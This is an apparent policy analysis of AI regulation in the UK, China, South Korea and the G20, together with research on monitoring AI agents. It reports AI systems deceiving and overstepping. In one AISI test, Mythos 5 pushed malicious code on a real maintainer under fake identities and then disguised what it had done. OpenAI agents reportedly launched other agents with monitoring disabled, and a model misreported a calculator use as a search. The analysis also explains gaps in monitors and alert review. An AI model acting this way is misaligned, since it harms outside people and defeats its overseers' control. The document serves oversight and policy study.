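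In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a network without human help in all 12 of its runs. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Astra's results imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate above about 78% on this network, because 0.78^12 is about 5%.

The attack in the test was easier than a real one because the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, still responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

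This was a capability test, so it provides little evidence about whether a monitor would have caught the model. AISI could find out by repeating the test with a defending team and monitors reading the model's actions.

### The government test that reached real people

The AI Security Institute (AISI) itself caused one of the summer's incidents. From 25 to 28 July, agents in one of its hacking tests acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

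In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity, according to Scientific American. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute knows of no harm.

The institute was unsure how far the model recognised that its targets were real, according to a passage from its technical paper quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. In later replays, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate, so confusion about the setting can't be the whole explanation.

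Staff discovered the activity up to three days after it began, when general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic, and contained the agents within about an hour. A monitor that read the agents' actions could probably have raised an alarm when an agent first created a false identity.

A government tester runs the same risks as a company, and AISI had left internet access on. AISI published an account of the incident and the number of runs, so outsiders can calculate how often the behaviour occurred, but no AI law required it to. Legislators who want governments to test models should require the testers, too, to contain the models, keep records and report incidents, and should have someone outside the testing body investigate failures.

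### British plans for legislation

The Hugging Face breach led members of Parliament to question Britain's reliance on voluntary commitments. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also asked whether the government was considering new statutory requirements.

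British ministers intend to seek international agreement before they introduce a dedicated AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In the meantime, they are pursuing a cybersecurity bill that would cover essential services, data centres and managed IT providers. Companies would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If an escaped model broke into a hospital's computer systems, the hospital might have to report the attack, but the bill as the government describes it would not require the model's developer to do so.

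### China's binding rules

China regulates AI through several measures, most of them issued by its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Officials can suspend a service that seriously breaks the rules. American legislators are still debating that power.

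The assessments mainly concern content. A 2024 technical document, which became a recommended national standard the next year, calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and at most 5% of the harmless ones. These pass marks are clearer than any in the EU Code or SB 53, but a model could meet all of them and still escape from a sandbox, because the questions test what it says rather than what it does as an agent.

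China's labelling measures took effect in September 2025. Services must put visible labels on much AI-generated content and record its source in the file's metadata. This helps people trace a fake video but does little to control an agent that sends commands to a server.

Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added an article on AI. It commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and assessment. The article is binding law, but it describes what the state will do and does not require developers to monitor their models.

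The Interim Measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, so they do not cover models used only internally. Separate rules from November 2025 require network operators to report major cybersecurity incidents within one hour for critical infrastructure and four hours for most others. As in the British bill, the operator of the affected network is responsible for reporting.

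### What Chinese guidance says about loss of control

China's fullest official treatment of loss of control of AI is in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in September 2025. The first version warns, more vividly than any American statute, that AI might acquire outside resources, replicate itself and try to seize control from people. The revised version makes preventing loss of control a guiding principle and recommends that people keep ultimate control of AI systems.

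The framework is guidance, so regulators cannot fine a company for ignoring it. It also gives no test for whether a model has become hard to control. Regulators could turn parts of it into binding standards, as they have often done with technical documents on content. For now, the dangers closest to control research appear in the part of Chinese policy with the least legal force.

Other countries have a direct interest in how China regulates AI because Chinese companies release the weights of many strong models. The AI Security Institute found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, open models had trailed by six to ten months. Foreign users who download the weights do not need a Chinese service, so China's service rules offer little protection against those who misuse the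 models.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with more compute than a threshold the government has set at 10^26 operations, the same figure as California's. The company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also have a risk management system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the science ministry the results of this work.

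These duties apply only to systems that exceed the compute threshold, use the most advanced technology, and pose a risk of broad, serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. A few models were already above the compute threshold when the Act took effect, but officials said that no model in the world met all the conditions.

The monitoring duty goes further than California's in one respect, since it requires a company to have a system for detecting incidents, not only to report those it notices. But Article 32 sets no detection rate and no deadline for reporting an individual incident, and it does not mention deception or evasion of control. A company could comply by reviewing its logs once a day, which may be too slow to stop an AI from escaping.

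Enforcement is weak so far. The ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. California, by comparison, can fine a large developer $1 million for a single violation. The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, so none is likely before late January 2027. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea, which gives officials someone to contact.

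### How common such duties are

South Korea is unusual in having a binding safety duty based on training compute. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined countries and regions that host no frontier developer but still influence how people use frontier models. It counted the EU as one jurisdiction and looked for rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses or capabilities, and serious incidents.

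Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of these areas as of 30 July 2026. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction imposed a binding duty on a model developer to evaluate its model. Korea's Act requires companies to assess risks but does not prescribe any test, so it is compatible with this finding.

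Most of the duties fall on companies that use AI, under laws that regulators already enforced for other reasons. Prohibitions cover how people use a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A regulator with such rules usually has to wait for harm before acting, and it may have no authority over the developer that could prevent the harm from happening again. Almost every evaluation body in the study also lacks the power to act on its findings, as does AISI.

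Counting provisions has limits, because a vague sentence in a strategy counts as much as a detailed duty, but the proportion in binding law still gives a fair idea of how little a developer is obliged to do. Schwab and colleagues also discuss Anton Leicht's sceptical view that countries without frontier developers should concentrate on how people use AI, since they have little power over companies abroad. He is probably right about most of these countries acting alone. His argument is less convincing for reporting duties, because a company that already writes an incident report for the EU can send a copy to South Korea or Brazil with little extra work.

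### The proposed Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement on 30 November 2026. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
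- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

These aims are written down only as a British proposal, which does not define control or set a compute threshold, reporting deadline or penalty. AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December, which could fill some of these gaps.

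The first aim conflicts with the advice the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent Burnham the day before. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes the institute's directors as writing that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. If they are right, no government could honestly certify that a frontier model always does what people want. The second half of the aim, noticing a problem and stepping in, is more realistic, and developers could be tested on it.

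Another difficulty is that the G20 leaders' summit is not until November 2027. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks models can complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and by February was doubling in under five. At one doubling every five months, it would grow roughly fivefold by the summit. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

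### The American and Chinese statements after Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed AI in Shenzhen earlier in November. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters). Voice of America noted that this agreement did not appear in any of the written statements released after the talks.

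| Statement | Where it appears | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People "always retain control over AI systems" (Burnham) | British government press release | Which systems, what counts as control, who checks |
| AI stays "always under human control" | China's written account of the talks | The same, and whether the US accepts the wording |
| People are involved in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's interview | Which decisions, how much involvement, whether China agrees |
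| The two countries need some "joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks | What the guardrails are |

Even the scope of the military understanding is unclear. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (The News International, 2026) quotes Bessent as referring to "any military decisions". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the understanding as covering major decisions, and notes that neither side has explained how it would work. If "any" is accurate, the pledge would cover missile defences that already fire automatically because no person could react in time, and it is hard to believe that either government meant to give those up.

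An earlier agreement was narrower and better documented. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The agreement had no means of verification either, but each government could cite the other's account.

### What human control would have to mean

Bessent used the word "involved", which is much weaker than "in control". An officer who has ten seconds to approve each target on a computer's list is involved in the decision, but to control it, the officer needs enough time and information to judge it and must be able to refuse without being punished for slowing things down. An inspector could test for this control by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones. If the officer approves 95 out of 100 planted errors, the human check is close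 to worthless, even if it satisfies the rules.

Civilian AI agents can take too many actions for people to check each one. If a company's agents took a million significant actions a day and each took a person 30 seconds to check, checking them all would require more than 1,000 people working eight-hour days. If software selected 1% of the actions for review, about ten people could check them. But the company's claim of human control would then depend mostly on the software, and on how many dangerous actions were in the 99% that nobody saw.

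The EU Code's definition of loss of control is a better starting point because inspectors could check separately whether people can direct, modify and shut down a model. Shutdown is the easiest to check. An inspector could choose a running model without warning, ask the developer to stop every copy, time the process and examine the records for copies the developer missed. The inspector could also test modification by asking for a specific change in behaviour and seeing whether it lasts through further training.

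Whether people can reliably direct a model is much harder to establish, because it depends on how the model behaves in situations nobody has tested. Tests may not settle the question either, since Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being examined in 85% of runs in AISI's evaluation. An agreement could still require developers to report every known case where a model ignored or evaded an instruction, which would provide some evidence from ordinary use.

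Military systems would be harder to inspect than civilian ones. Arms control inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for human approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and an army could change the setting after the inspectors leave. Neither the United States nor China is likely to show the other its targeting software. The two countries could take more modest steps, such as publishing their rules for human approval and telling each other about accidents. They could use the AI dialogue and the channel for AI incidents that the United States announced with China in September to begin this work.

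Britain can act before any of this happens. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close gaps in their own laws before they agree on which AI capabilities to prohibit. Parliament could give AISI the right to run surprise shutdown tests on frontier models that companies operate in Britain, and require developers to report any model escapes to it. Burnham could then show the G20 a working example of human control.

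## Whether monitoring research can supply the evidence the laws need

Frontier AI laws assume that developers can detect the behaviour they must report, that models behave in pre-release tests roughly as they will in use, and that outsiders can tell whether safeguards work. Research from 2025 and 2026 supports these assumptions fairly well for common, minor misbehaviour, but much less well for the rare, severe events that most of the laws address.

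### Nine genuine alerts among ten thousand

Suppose a company's agents complete a million sessions in a week and ten of them are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless sessions | About 10,000 | About 990,000 | 999,990 |

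The monitor classifies 99% of all sessions correctly, but only one alert in about 1,100 is genuine. Harmless sessions are so much more common than harmful ones that even a small error rate produces far more false alerts than true ones.

If a person needs ten minutes to check an alert, the company needs about 42 full-time reviewers to keep up. With ten reviewers, the backlog would grow by about 7,600 alerts a week. An alert raised at the end of the fourth week would wait nearly 13 weeks, assuming staff read alerts in order.

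Reporting deadlines do little about this delay, because those in California's law and the FRONTIER Act start only once the developer has learned of an incident. A company could argue that it has not learned of an incident until someone reads the alert, so it could report the incident three months after it happened and still meet the deadline. Legislators could close this gap by setting a maximum time between an alert and a human review.

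The company might respond by making its monitor more selective. If the monitor flagged only 0.1% of harmless sessions but caught only 70% of harmful ones, it would produce about 1,000 alerts, seven of them genuine, and four or five reviewers could handle them. But three harmful sessions would raise no alert, and the company would probably never have to report them. None of the laws specifies how to balance missed sessions against reviewers' workload.

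### How companies review alerts now

In practice, companies use more AI to sort the alerts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them, after other AI systems have filtered and summarised the rest. At that rate, people would need almost four years to read the 10,000 alerts in the illustration, though a company could presumably speed up in an emergency.

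A second filter can greatly reduce the number of false alerts that reviewers see. If it kept 90% of the genuine alerts and 1% of the false ones, reviewers would see about eight genuine alerts among 108. However, the filter may wrongly flag the same harmless sessions as the first monitor, and it cannot recover the harmful session that the first monitor missed. Anthropic has said that it did not extensively evaluate its summarising and human review steps, so nobody outside the company can tell how many genuine incidents those steps miss.

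People also make mistakes when they do read a transcript. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged transcripts and 17 of 49 harmless ones. At these rates, if only 1% of transcripts involved sabotage, about 1.6% of flags would be correct. Reviewers with the same hit rate would recognise about five of the nine genuine alerts in the illustration.

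That comparison is probably too pessimistic for many incidents, because sabotaged research is unusually hard to spot. An agent that breaks into another company's server leaves clearer evidence. The experiment also used only 22 different transcripts, and the auditors knew to expect sabotage about half the time. But California requires companies to report some cases in which an AI deceives its developer's monitors, and those may look more like hidden sabotage than like a break-in.

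A prompt review may not stop an agent quickly. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose measuring the total time from an agent's action to a fix, which is the sum of the delays from action to alert, from alert to review, and from review to fix.

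Monitors are also better at finding problems their designers anticipated. *Hodoscope* (2026) notes that most monitors check for failures specified in advance. It presents a tool that instead looks for behaviour much more common in one group of agents than in others, and a person then decides whether the difference matters. This could reveal a new problem when a company changes models, but is less likely to help if the old model behaves the same way.

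Better monitoring can also increase a company's legal exposure. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that thorough monitoring creates evidence against a company and triggers duties to intervene, whereas a company with minimal monitoring can plausibly claim ignorance. This strengthens the case for a rule covering incidents a developer should have known about. Regulators could also offer lower penalties to companies that find and report their own failures.

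### Evaluation awareness

If a model recognises a test and behaves better because of it, the test will understate how often the model misbehaves in use. Recognition alone does not prove that the model changed its behaviour, because it may notice a test and behave as it otherwise would. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) therefore distinguishes a model's ability to identify a test when asked from its mentioning a test without being asked.

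In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real conversations. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each kind of ordinary test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Without being asked, it mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

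Evidence also suggests that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and less often when they introduced such reasoning. A good test result may therefore partly reflect the model's belief that it is being tested.

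More realistic tests would help, but the AISI case study suggests that some awareness of being tested may be unavoidable. Many of the most serious risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies do not yet give to models. A model asked to run a power station could therefore reasonably suspect a test, however convincing the details were.

Developers can measure part of the problem by counting how often a model mentions being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares this rate in safety evaluations with the rate in ordinary use. The two were similar except in tests where users try to trick the model into breaking its rules. A regulator could ask every developer for this comparison, although it would miss any awareness of testing that a model doesn't express.

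### Forecasting behaviour from real conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to avoid artificial tests. They took real conversations with an older model, removed identifying information, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the number of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four models in the GPT-5 series.

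When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half after release, the forecasts got the direction of the change right 84% of the time. In the categories where OpenAI also had a set of deliberately difficult prompts, the forecasts were right 92% of the time, while predictions based on those prompts were right 54% of the time. The new model also showed signs of knowing it was being tested about as rarely during the forecasting tests as in real use.

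But the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that each misbehaviour would be as common as with the previous model. One forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. In calculator hacking, the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers may be able to fix.

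Rare disasters are harder to forecast. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing one. A developer would need to simulate about 30 million to have a 95% chance of seeing one. This kind of forecast therefore cannot show that the catastrophes defined in the state laws are sufficiently unlikely.

Agents are also difficult to test, because their behaviour depends on the files and services around them. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the replies of those systems, using the original code and records of past sessions. When the simulator had all this information, a checking model could hardly tell simulated work from real work. That is encouraging for office coding, but it does not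 solve the general problem that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes, which is that nobody can list every sequence of actions open to a flexible agent. People therefore also need to supervise the agent while it runs.

Outside auditors can use a less accurate version of the method. When the researchers used public conversations instead of OpenAI's private data, their average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That could be accurate enough to compare companies on common misbehaviour in chat. But the public conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and contain little that resembles the work of today's agents.

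Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish the expected rate of each known misbehaviour before release and the observed rate afterwards. If a law required this, regulators could check whether a company's tests had predicted the observed rates, and could give less weight to its next safety report if its forecasts were consistently wrong.

### Three ways to examine a company's safeguards

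An auditor also has to consider the people and procedures around a model. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies three methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to a coding agent inside an imaginary AI company. The company is based on public documents and has reasonable safeguards, including sandboxes, automated monitors and human review of code.

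| Method | What it examines | Main finding in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) | Whether the published plan for control is complete | The plan leaves several important jobs without an owner |
| Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) | How a safety instruction could be missing, wrong or late | Staff may stop an agent only after it has done damage |
| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | How ordinary variations in work can combine into a failure | Several safeguards may weaken together over time |

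The first finding matters most for existing law. Public documents do not identify who reports incidents, who can pause or restrict an agent, who maintains the rules on access, or who assesses catastrophic risk and writes the quarterly summaries. California requires large developers to do some of this work. Companies may well have assigned these jobs internally, but an outsider cannot tell from the published record whether anybody is responsible for them.

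A stop order can come late because procedures are slow or because the warning was delayed. OpenAI and Anthropic have described monitors that review finished sessions, so a warning about code may arrive after staff have added it to the company's software.

The drift in safeguards is less obvious. For example, staff might grant an agent an exception to finish an urgent job, then remove an alert that has produced only false alarms, while the number of code changes grows faster than the number of reviewers. Each decision may be sensible, but together these changes can let the same problem through every safeguard. Switching to a new model can have a similar effect immediately if the monitors are still tuned to the old one.

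Carlucci and colleagues do not show that any real company has these problems. Other analysts might draw the system differently. FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it is poorly suited to an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. Still, auditors can use the analysis to decide where to look, and testing the model alone would have revealed none of these weaknesses.

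### Metrics for auditors

Carlucci and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for regular figures on how safeguards are operating. A published framework can describe a monitor that staff have since stopped maintaining, but regulators could see from figures over time that the monitor was getting worse.

| Metric | What it could reveal to an auditor | What it could reveal to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
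| Monitoring coverage | Which agent activity nobody watches | Where to act without being seen |
| Time from alert to intervention | Whether staff can stop an agent before it does damage | How long an attack can continue |
| Number and age of sandbox exceptions | Whether temporary permissions have become permanent | Which restrictions are weakest |
| Code changes per reviewer | Whether reviewers have time to read what they approve | When a harmful change is likely to get through |

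Because of these security risks, Carlucci and colleagues propose two levels of disclosure: combined or redacted figures for the public, and the full data, in confidence, for a designated auditor. This seems right, since an auditor needs the list of unmonitored systems but the public does not. The auditor would hold valuable information about several companies and would need strong security of its own.

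OpenAI has reported monitoring about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. At that rate, about 1,000 of every million sessions would go unmonitored. The gap is small if those sessions are a random sample, but it could be serious if they include the ones with the most dangerous permissions. Pistillo and colleagues note that some OpenAI agents have launched other agents with monitoring disabled.

None of these metrics measures whether reviewers recognise a problem when they see it. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting known flaws, such as a hidden weakness in a code change, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security already tests screeners in a similar way, by showing images of fake weapons on their X-ray displays. Apollo Research has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors with planted flaws, but nobody has published a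 comparable test of the human reviewers. Such a test would probably overstate their performance somewhat, because people are more careful when they suspect they are being tested.

Outside assessors' access to evidence is another limit. Pistillo and colleagues report that redactions covered most of the decisive evidence in the most extensive outside assessment so far. A planned check on how much computing power the company devoted to safety was also dropped midway. An independent verification organisation under the FRONTIER Act would have a legal right to much of this evidence, so it could probably verify more than an assessor that relies on a company's voluntary cooperation.

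Auditors would still lack agreed standards for judging what they find. Ziosi and colleagues identify open problems at all five stages of risk management:

- planning, including the scope of the assessment and the criteria for acceptable risk
- identifying what could go wrong
- analysing how likely and how severe it would be
- deciding whether the risk is acceptable
- reducing it

Most existing AI standards were written for narrow systems with a fairly clear purpose. A general-purpose model has many possible uses, and its abilities change with the instructions and tools people give it. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

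The review leaves out monitoring, recording and reporting to keep its scope manageable. Incident laws depend most on these activities, so regulators probably face more unsolved problems than the review lists.

### Restricting what agents can do

One response to weak monitoring is to rely on it less. Reed and colleagues argue that a company using agents must set technical limits on what the agents can do, rather than only reviewing their decisions afterwards. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) goes further and opposes building agents that can write and run their own code beyond set limits. The companion report on agents in *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) starts from the principle of least privilege, under which an agent gets only the permissions its task requires.

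Restrictions can also make monitoring much easier. In the earlier illustration, suppose only 20,000 of the million sessions have permissions that could cause serious harm, and all ten harmful sessions are among them. If the company monitors just these sessions, the same monitor produces about 209 alerts, nine of them genuine, and one full-time reviewer could check them all.

The best objection to restrictions is that agents may get around them. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that training can encourage an agent to circumvent guardrails that block its goal, and OpenAI's agents did reach the internet from a test that was supposed to be offline. Restrictions also make agents less useful, so staff will be tempted to grant exceptions. Laws therefore shouldn't rely on restrictions alone, but these problems are only a weak argument against using them. A law could reasonably begin by restricting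 a few actions that agents rarely need to take alone, such as changing their monitors' settings, and require auditors to test whether the limits hold.

### An international monitoring body

Another proposal is to look for loss of control from outside the companies. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, recommend an international network of monitors, independent of frontier developers, that could start with philanthropic money. The network would use public evidence, such as conversations that users post online, records of internet infrastructure, and differences between what an agent tells its operators and what it does.

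Such a body could begin work without a new statute, which may appeal to people who want to avoid more regulation. An international scientific panel already exists, but the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes the panel's task as producing regular assessments and briefs, which is different from watching for incidents as they happen. Outsiders can also notice what developers miss. Hugging Face, for example, detected the intrusion into its own systems before OpenAI connected the intrusion to OpenAI's agents.

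The strongest reply comes from Bollinger and colleagues themselves, who call public sources "complementary, not primary" and accept that these sources alone cannot catch a loss of control as it happens or confirm one with much certainty. AI and cloud companies hold many of the most useful records, and an agent that runs entirely on a company's own machines leaves few public traces. They therefore want regulators to have access to closed data as well. The body would be a useful check on what companies report, but it could not replace a duty to report, especially for models used only internally.

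### Contracts before statutes

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose starting with steps companies can take before legislators act. A company would publish who can stop a model and who is responsible for each major decision. It would also publish how long each new model took to build, how long an independent team took to check it, and a rule stating which checks must be complete before the next major step.

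Companies would then sign contracts giving an outside supervisor the power to stop certain actions, such as releasing a model above a set capability level or letting agents operate outside a sandbox. The supervisor would be paid from a shared fund, so no company could cut off its pay after an unwelcome decision. Statutes would come last. American banking has a precedent for this. Before the country had a central bank, New York's banks accepted inspections by their shared clearing house, which could suspend or expel any bank that failed an inspection.

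This approach could produce evidence sooner than legislation could. A contract could give the supervisor the metrics that Carlucci and colleagues recommend and allow it to plant test flaws. Legislators could later copy whatever worked. Three of the four people behind the proposal work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have some interest in its adoption, but they are candid about its limits.

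The main limit of a contract is that it binds only the companies that sign it. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a company facing a costly stop order could withdraw, restructure or move the work to another country. They want customers, investors and cloud providers to make supervision a condition of doing business, which might keep some companies in. This would put much less pressure on a developer with its own money and data centres, which could be the one that most needs supervision. Contracts are still a sensible way to test the supervisor's powers, provided legislators do not wait for every company to sign before making those powers binding.
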